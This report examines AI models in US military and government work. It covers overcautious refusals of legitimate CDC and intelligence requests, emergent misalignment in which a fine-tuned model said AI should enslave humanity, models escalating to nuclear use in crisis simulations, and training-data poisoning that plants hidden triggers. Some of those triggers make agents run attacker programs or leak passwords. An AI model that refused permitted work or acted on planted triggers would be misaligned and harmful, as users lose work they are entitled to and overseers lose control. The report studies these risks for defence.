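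Whether the trade in the example is worth making depends on how much harm each error does. An analyst with time to spare can rephrase a refused question or ask a colleague, but no one can undo an unlawful search. During an attack, the refusal may be the more harmful error. The Pentagon could reasonably argue that most of its users' requests are lawful, so it loses more from refusals than a consumer service would. But it needs some refusals to protect itself, because some requests will come from an insider looking for secrets to sell, or from instructions an enemy has hidden in a document.

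### The refusals at the CDC and the making of Claude Gov

The best-documented wrongful refusals in government happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. According to Judge Lin's August order in the Northern District of California case *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the CDC was using Anthropic's general commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected Anthropic of malice or carelessness, or that it disliked the solution.

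The order does not describe the prompts. A likely explanation for the refusals is that questions about dangerous germs resemble questions about biological weapons, which Anthropic trains Claude not to help with. A disease specialist and a would-be attacker may both ask how a pathogen spreads through the air. The order also does not specify whether the refusals came from the trained model or a filter around it. This affects the remedy, because engineers can quickly loosen a filter for one customer, whereas a trained refusal may require new standing instructions or a new model.

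Claude was also refusing intelligence work, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), which lists refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. The article favours the Pentagon and is careless about who wrote the appeals court's opinion, but its list is consistent with Anthropic's statement that Claude Gov refuses less when it handles classified information. The article mentions the refusals before it discusses Claude Gov, so they may have come from the ordinary model.

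Anthropic has not published how it trained Claude Gov to refuse less. Drawing on public and private sources, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov handled classified material better but was not a "helpful only" model. The industry uses this term for models that developers train to follow instructions but do not train to refuse. According to the same post, Claude Gov had outside filters that could block requests, but Lin's order, which rests on unrebutted sworn evidence, contradicts this.

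The CDC episode supports the Pentagon's complaint that commercial models refuse legitimate work. It is weak evidence that Anthropic's models were unfit for military use, because the CDC did not have the government version and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the appeals court cited.

### Side effects of retraining

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for everything, so changing one behaviour may change others. In a passage quoted by the D.C. Circuit, Dario Amodei describes Anthropic's training as working through "high-level principles and values" that give Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". If a refusal comes from this general character, it may be hard to remove without changing other behaviour.

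In the best-known experiment on such side effects, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaw. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

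When the users in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the alarming answers did not appear. This suggests that the model was learning something about what sort of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it.

Betley and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which is closer to what the Pentagon asked for. It complied with far more harmful requests than the insecure-code model did, but gave far fewer alarming answers to the unrelated questions. So the experiment gives little reason to expect that a model trained to refuse less will turn malicious. It also shows that refusals are a poor guide to the rest of a model's behaviour, since testers who measured only refusals would have judged the insecure-code model safer.

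Good behaviour can also spread from one task to another. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Their misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the models themselves into fictional dilemmas, a rather different task from advising someone else. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases much like those in the test, its test score improved but its results in separate audits did not.

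That last result shows the risk of choosing a model by its refusal rate. The Intercept found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI may receive the Pentagon's own test datasets for military uses under their July 2025 contracts. This is sensible, because suppliers cannot otherwise know what the work looks like. But if a supplier trains a model on those requests, the model will refuse fewer of them whether or not analysts notice any difference in their daily work. The Pentagon needs to withhold some requests from suppliers and test for more than refusals. Kutasov and colleagues' results also suggest that a better way to reduce refusals is to teach the model why a cleared analyst may receive an answer that a stranger may not. Nobody has published a test of this on a military model.

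A model can also break the rules when nobody has made a forbidden request. If it does a permitted job and then does something nobody asked for, its refusal rate can still be zero. On a classified network, where an AI agent may be able to open files or send messages, such an action could be more dangerous than a refusal.

### Limits in the weights, in filters and in the contract

A supplier that wants to prevent some use of its model can train the model to refuse, put filters around it, or write a prohibition into the contract. OpenAI claims to do all three on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the deal and extended on 2 March, describes the terms and quotes some of the contract.

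| Place of the limit | OpenAI's published terms | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI supplies no "guardrails off" models and none without safety training | OpenAI from its training records; the Pentagon by testing |
| Filters | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses, and deploys only in the cloud | OpenAI, if its cleared staff can see the results; the Pentagon by testing |
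| Contract | All lawful purposes, with restrictions on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions | Whoever can see what users do with the answers |

Limits trained into a model's weights still apply behind an air gap and are the hardest to adjust. Neither the Pentagon nor the developer can confirm these limits by inspecting the weights, and testing will not find every refusal the model might produce.

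Filters are easier to change, because engineers can replace a classifier without retraining the model. OpenAI says its classifiers will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the company's red lines (the uses it rules out). To do so, someone at OpenAI must be able to see what the classifiers flag, which on an air-gapped network requires cleared staff working inside it. OpenAI says it will have such staff, both engineers and safety researchers, but does not explain how much of the traffic they may see or what they may tell colleagues without a clearance. The February agreement has a section on "System Oversight" that might answer this, but the government blacked out all of it.

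OpenAI's contract forbids using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Even with full access, a classifier sees only text, and a request to rank ten targets may be worded identically whether an officer will study the ranking or a machine will use it to fire. OpenAI answers that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, and that it deploys only in the cloud. This rules out a drone that must work without a radio link, but it doesn't obviously rule out a weapon that receives orders over a network from a model in a data centre.

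The contract covers purposes that a filter cannot detect, but its wording leaves the Pentagon considerable discretion. The limit on weapons depends partly on the department's own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published extract, however, the only policy tied to a specific version by its date is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Under the surveillance clause added in March, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans within the United States. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" made this limit easy to evade. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted OpenAI's claim that the contract excludes intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. Carson co-founded a political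 group that Anthropic partly funds, but outsiders can't prove Carson wrong without seeing the full contract.

OpenAI repeated its three restrictions in July in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke them, but it would first have to learn of the breach.

OpenAI argues that its arrangement is stronger than those of rivals that loosened their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read its scores, so OpenAI's filters would be a stronger limit if they work as OpenAI describes. Amodei called the filters "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was writing about a competitor on the day OpenAI took over the business.

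If OpenAI is right about its filters, the Pentagon has given it more power over a running system than Anthropic had. A company that runs and updates the filters on a live system could block requests, deliberately or by mistake, which is the kind of interference Michael had feared from Anthropic. The appeals court's reasoning seems to cover this too, since National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court considered what a supplier does to a product's function, not the supplier's motive. The Pentagon evidently trusts OpenAI more, has accepted the risk, or has limited the filters in passages that outsiders cannot read.

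Government disclosure rules don't fill this gap. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office tells agencies what to ask of companies that sell them language models. A company that resells another developer's model may have to reveal any filters, standing instructions or fine-tuning it has added, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract language based on the memo. But the memo exempts national security systems and only encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

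## Asking the same question twice: repeated prompts and crisis simulations

Engineers can turn off the randomness in how a model chooses each token, but on most servers the same question can still get different answers because of the way computers add numbers.

An investigator who uses an agency's logs to find out why an analyst received a certain answer will want to repeat the question and get the same answer. But the model may answer differently even if its weights stay fixed between updates.

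### Temperature, and a test with it set to zero

The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much a higher score raises a token's probability. Each probability is proportional to e raised to the power of the token's score divided by the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a 73 per cent chance at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

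At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. This doesn't make the model more accurate, because the highest-scoring token can still lead to a wrong answer.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with the temperature at zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

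All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which included the physicist's birth date. From the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. The researchers counted answers as different whenever the text differed, even if the facts agreed, so the test doesn't show how often the variation would mislead anyone.

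### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store such numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records separately how large the number is. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the rest of 1,253.4. The computer rounds like this after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total:

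- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the sum rounds back to that number, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the lower line, the two large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

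A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer to score a single token. If the order of addition changes in any of these sums, the last digits of the score may change.

### How other users change an answer

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got an identical result every time. This is evidence against a popular explanation for why repeated prompts get different answers, which is that the processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. The result for one row of a table did change when the researchers multiplied that row alone instead of in a batch of 2,048.

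1. The server gathers requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, because the processor is far more efficient that way. The number it handles at once, the batch size, depends on how many people are using the system.
2. The software chooses a method of calculation to suit the batch. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits a long sum between several cores and then adds the partial sums.
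3. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, and the token's score changes slightly. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small errors accumulate from one layer to the next.
4. The highest-scoring token usually stays in the lead. If two tokens are almost tied, though, a tiny change can reverse them, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains.
5. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one. From there the two answers can drift apart, as the Feynman answers did after the 103rd token.

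The server would produce the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user controls what the others ask, so a repeated prompt can get a different answer. An air gap doesn't prevent this, because the other users are colleagues on the same network.

In the simplest case, only the number of other requests matters. But many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the other requests in a batch can affect which parts handle a given token. Users can therefore influence each other's answers, but this isn't a leak, because no user's text appears in another's answer.

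Hardware also causes variation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes that answers can differ when operators divide the same model among a different number of processors. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), successive generations of NVIDIA's processors also round intermediate results in different and officially undocumented ways. If evaluators test a model on one generation of machines and the agency runs it on another, some near-ties between candidate words will resolve differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models that write out long reasoning before they answer are more affected, because an early difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

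### Fixing the order, and what it costs

Engineers can fix this by making the software add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which is called batch-invariant computation. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines this way and repeated the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Batch-invariant software is slower because it cannot always use the fastest method for each batch. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the ordinary software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with an improved routine took 42.

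Later software is still slower when set to give consistent answers. By default, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, are fast but can produce answers that depend on the batch, according to *CoRun* (2026). Users can choose a batch-invariant mode instead. SGLang's version, introduced in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work. As of November 2026, *IsoMoE* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at up to 52 per cent for Llama-3 models on NVIDIA's H100 processors.

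Researchers are looking for methods with less overhead. *CoRun* pads incomplete batches so that all batches have the same shape, which lets the server keep most of its fast routines. *LLM-42* lets the server generate tokens quickly and then verifies them.

For a classified network, halving throughput could mean twice as many machines inside the secure facility. An agency might accept that expense for a few important systems. Repeatability would help most with investigations. *DiFR* notes that if the model, software and hardware are fixed and the computation is batch-invariant, a checker can rerun a request and compare the results exactly. An investigator could use this to confirm that a logged answer came from the approved model. The agency would have to keep the old weights and software, the full input with all retrieved documents, and a machine of the same type. If sampling was on, it would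 also need to have recorded the random numbers.

### The crisis simulations of 2024

A fixed order of addition does not help two analysts get the same assessment if they phrase the same question differently. Researchers have studied this kind of consistency in simulated military crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential simulation in which eight copies of a model played the leaders of eight invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, they chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

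When models choose from a fixed list of options, their answers are easy to compare but unlike real advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let five models write their own recommendations to an American president in a crisis over Taiwan. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared all 190 possible pairs and repeated the exercise 20 times.

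Their measure of inconsistency runs from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. To calibrate it, they altered ordinary texts and scored the changes. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated any score of 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning differed. All five models showed far more inconsistency than synonyms or rearrangement could explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

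Those answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, so some variation was expected. Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could cause more inconsistency than random sampling had. An agency that sets the temperature to zero and buys batch-invariant software may therefore have dealt with only the smaller source of inconsistency.

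### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran much longer crisis simulations with newer models. His *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports 21 games, totalling 329 turns, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. In every game, the models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union.

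In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The model chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number hidden from the models, with 0 for returning to the starting position, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

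Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the scale, and only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

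| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Passed the threshold for strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, both times by accident |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The 95 per cent figure for tactical use may include games in which a model threatened cities without ever using a weapon. Payne counts every action that scores 450 or more, but two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats rather than strikes. Accidents could also take a model's action above a threshold that the model had not chosen to cross.

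The most useful result for anyone testing a model is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had deadlines. In the nine games with no deadline except a 40-turn limit, it was so restrained that its opponents took advantage. In the 12 games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it passed the tactical threshold every time it played. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then on the 19th ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as controlled and strictly limited to military targets. An accident turned them into all-out war. An evaluator who used only the open-ended scenarios would have approved the model for deployment as cautious, without seeing that it could behave very differently under time pressure.

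Payne concedes that the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the leader's prompt included a statement that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, it included a warning that the nation would fall and a statement that all options must be considered. A better test would be to run the same scenario with and without the deadline, changing nothing else.

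Payne also ran too few games to separate a tendency from luck. Seven scenarios and six pairings, counting each model against itself, make 42 combinations, but Payne ran only 21 games. If a model behaved strangely in one game, nobody can tell how often it would do so again.

### Thousands of prompts, five times each

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) filled this gap by repeating every question. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that sells AI testing and software to the US government. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

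In 76 of the scenarios, the model had to recommend how far to escalate a crisis. It could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of these prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72 per cent, and China's DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least, at 25 per cent. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. For 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

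The models were more consistent than the 43 per cent figure might suggest. If a model gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time, five answers would all match only about 44 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 1 and shuffled the options on every run, so the figure reflects both deliberate randomness and any effect of the order. The mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear answers is a more serious problem, because an officer who asked once would see only one kind of answer and have no sign that the other was likely too.

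Each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. They recommended a nuclear threat in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model. DeepSeek was among the models that recommended threats most often, but 78 per cent of its nuclear answers were to prompts to which it also gave at least one non-nuclear answer.

The results varied widely with the country the model advised. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and uses was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. The difference may fairly reflect how the two states behave, as Jensen and colleagues accept, but it may also reflect what journalists and scholars have written about them. Sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate significantly for only three models,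 by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7.

### The same scenario in Japanese

A faithful translation is a strict test of consistency because it changes the wording but not the meaning. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same short scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each version 30 times. The model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or morality.

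When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning easily, the rate was 40 per cent in English and zero in Japanese.

An AI model had translated the prompts, so a poorly translated phrase might have affected the results. To check, Touchent kept the prompt in English and added a sentence telling the model which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Differences in translation cannot explain that gap. The comparison also showed an effect Touchent had not set out to test. The same English prompt had produced launches in 40 per cent of runs without the added sentence, so telling the model to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

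Engineers routinely add standing instructions of this kind to deployed systems, and few would think to repeat a safety test after adding an instruction about language. Intelligence agencies also work in many languages. If one analyst asks a question in Korean and a colleague asks it in English, a supervisor may mistake a difference between the model's answers for a difference in the evidence.

### Objections to the simulations

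The results may reflect the games' rules as much as the models' behaviour. In Payne's scoring, the side that escalated further gained ground. A threat against cities counted at its full value only after either side had passed the tactical threshold, which made passing it more rewarding. The models could not see the numbers, but they saw the result of each turn. Under these rules, it is not very surprising that no model offered a concession.

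League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found less escalation in a different game. They let AI players set their own goals and describe their own moves in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

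Payne anticipated part of this criticism. He argues that if the Cold War setting had dictated the results, all three models would have behaved alike, but they behaved very differently on the same information. When GPT-5.2 played itself, for example, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. This is a good answer to the claim that the models merely acted out a script, but the rules could still have raised the level of escalation for all of them.

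Results for GPT-5.2, which appears in three of the studies, suggest how much the set-up matters.

| Study | What the model faced | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game, no deadline | Passed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne | Long game, deadline | Passed the tactical threshold in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options | Less than 2% of answers |
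| Touchent | One move, no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, since a model has many chances to cross a threshold in a game but only one when answering a single question. Even so, they make it pointless to ask how often GPT-5.2 "would" use nuclear weapons. Comparisons within a study, such as between Japanese and English, are far more trustworthy than any overall rate.

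Panda and Reddie (2026) raise another objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between models reveal something about models but little about how people would fight a war. They also suspect that the models' training data was skewed, because books and official statements on nuclear strategy contain a great deal about threats and resolve and little about backing down. Both points seem right, but neither is reassuring for an agency that uses a model. The agency needs to know how the model behaves, and a bias from the training data would still affect the model's advice.

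No one proposes to let a model launch missiles, but Payne (2026) argues in *Shall we play a game?* that the habits models show in crisis simulations matter wherever models support human strategists, which they are beginning to do. An assessment that makes a threat look normal could influence an officer who would never let a machine decide.

The weakest point in all this work is the lack of a human standard. Jensen and colleagues have no answers from people, so they can't say whether 43 per cent agreement is poor. Experts disagree on such questions, and an expert who answered the same question five times in an afternoon would remember the earlier answers. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models, which are now old, could be more aggressive than the experts.

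Multiple-choice questions are a further limitation, since real advice usually comes with conditions. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of fixed options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 on other subjects. At least one of two expert readers matched 28 of the 40 alternatives the models gave to the model's usual choice, so the fixed options distort the results somewhat but probably don't create them.

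None of the four 2026 studies tested Grok, which the Pentagon now uses in Maven alongside ChatGPT, or any model version built for classified work. Jensen and colleagues warn that a deployed system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the model alone. The Pentagon's evaluators, who test each version before deployment, would have to run such experiments on the whole system.

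### Repeatable answers that are still wrong

Suppose an agency runs its model at a temperature of zero with batch-invariant software. One analyst asks whether a brigade is preparing to move and gets the answer yes. Another asks whether the brigade's activity is consistent with a routine exercise and also gets the answer yes. Each could repeat the question 100 times and get exactly the same text, but the two analysts would still leave with opposite impressions of the same evidence.

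Better consistency would not make the answers right either. In Touchent's test, GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run, in every language, even when its side had already won. The prompt asked it to win, so launching was the correct move within the game, but it would be appalling advice to a real government, however consistently the model gave it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent on escalation of the models Jensen and colleagues tested, also recommended using a nuclear weapon most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

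Repeatability can hide a model's uncertainty. If a model leans 52 to 48 towards one assessment, sampling will produce both answers within a few attempts, and the analyst will learn that the question is close. At a temperature of zero, the analyst is likely to see the first assessment every time and may take it for certainty. Shrivastava and colleagues cite earlier research in which disagreement between a model's answers helped to reveal invented facts. *Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and argues against deterministic inference. That seems too strong for a system that investigators must be able to audit, but an agency could answer routine requests in a repeatable mode and sample several varied answers to important ones.

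Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends that evaluators introduce similar variation by running each prompt several times, shuffling the options, and changing the country, framing and context. Scale AI sells this kind of testing, but its data support the advice. An analyst could do a small version by hand, wording an important question three ways and running each version five times. That takes 15 times as much computing as asking once, which is too much for every request but reasonable for an assessment that might lead to a troop deployment. If the answers disagree, the analyst has to go back to the documents. The model may still be wrong even when they all agree, because all 15 answers come from the same weights and probably from the same retrieved reports.

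## Hidden triggers planted in training data

Someone who tampers with a model's training data can make the model misbehave only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Security researchers call this planted behaviour a backdoor. Asking a question in several ways can expose a model whose answers vary by accident, but it is much less useful for finding a backdoor, because every version of the question that lacks the trigger gets a normal answer.

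Developers take most of their training text from the open internet, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of that text to plant a hidden trigger, at least for a simple behaviour. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker would need a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an impractical amount for a large model.

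### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Each model normally received 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest size. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text.

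Researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict. A value of 50 is equivalent to picking each token at random from 50 equally likely ones. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size.

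Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked just as well. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

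Gibberish is harmless, and any user would notice it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The main experiment also stopped before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Whether a planted behaviour survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They poisoned the initial training text so that an AI agent would download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared, then fine-tuned the model on clean data. The finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of prompts that contained the trigger. The rate for a single try is lower, and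 could be as low as about 8 per cent. Smaller models were less affected.

However, the researchers had poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text, or about 500,000 documents. When they poisoned only 2,500 documents and used a less effective trigger, the command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts, a result from a single training run. The 250-document figure therefore shouldn't be applied to dangerous behaviours in finished models.

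Clean training can weaken or disable other planted behaviours. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues biased models towards one of two rival companies. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences disabled a trigger planted in an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

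The behaviours and training methods differ too much to say which trend would hold for a commercial model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting the false rule it has learned. A developer's later training may weaken a planted behaviour, but an agency can't rely on this.

### Triggers on an isolated network

An air gap doesn't keep out a planted behaviour, because the behaviour is in the weights that the agency imports. If the trigger is something that users type or that appears in their documents, the attacker doesn't need to send a signal to activate the behaviour.

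Researchers have already used ordinary text as a trigger. Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger was any file path that contained a certain company's name, and it worked equally well on paths not in the poisoned documents. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger was a system date in 2026. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used the city of Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, and the language of the user's request.

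A classification marking could in principle serve as a trigger. Attackers can learn what markings look like from declassified documents, and classified documents routinely carry them. Testers on an unclassified system might never enter one, so the model could pass every test there and misbehave once it reached SIPRNet. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who gives the model a declassified document might set off the trigger. The name of a military base or a weapon would make a narrower trigger. Nobody has reported either kind in a real model.

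The air gap limits what the behaviour can achieve. The agent in Hu and colleagues' experiment needed to download a program, and the one in *SilentCall* sent passwords to an outsider, so both attacks would fail without an outside connection. But a trigger that made a model mistranslate a message or write flawed code would not need one.

The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might hide biases in a future model. These experiments suggest that an outsider could also poison a model without its maker's knowledge by publishing text on the web, and excluding a distrusted supplier would not remove that risk.

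### How many tests would find one

If a behaviour appears on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it, because the chance that they all miss it is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.99.

Testers can also estimate an upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence.

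| Random tests | Chance of finding a one-in-a-million behaviour | Upper bound on the failure rate if no test fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users asked one question a day, a failure rate at the bound of 1 in 3,300 would produce about 500 failures a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model often receives many times more queries in use than in testing. It proposes measuring how close each test comes to failure and extrapolating from the worst cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents another method for estimating rare failures and tests it on overlong and repetitive answers. Both methods could greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but prompts similar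 to a precise trigger may show no sign of it.

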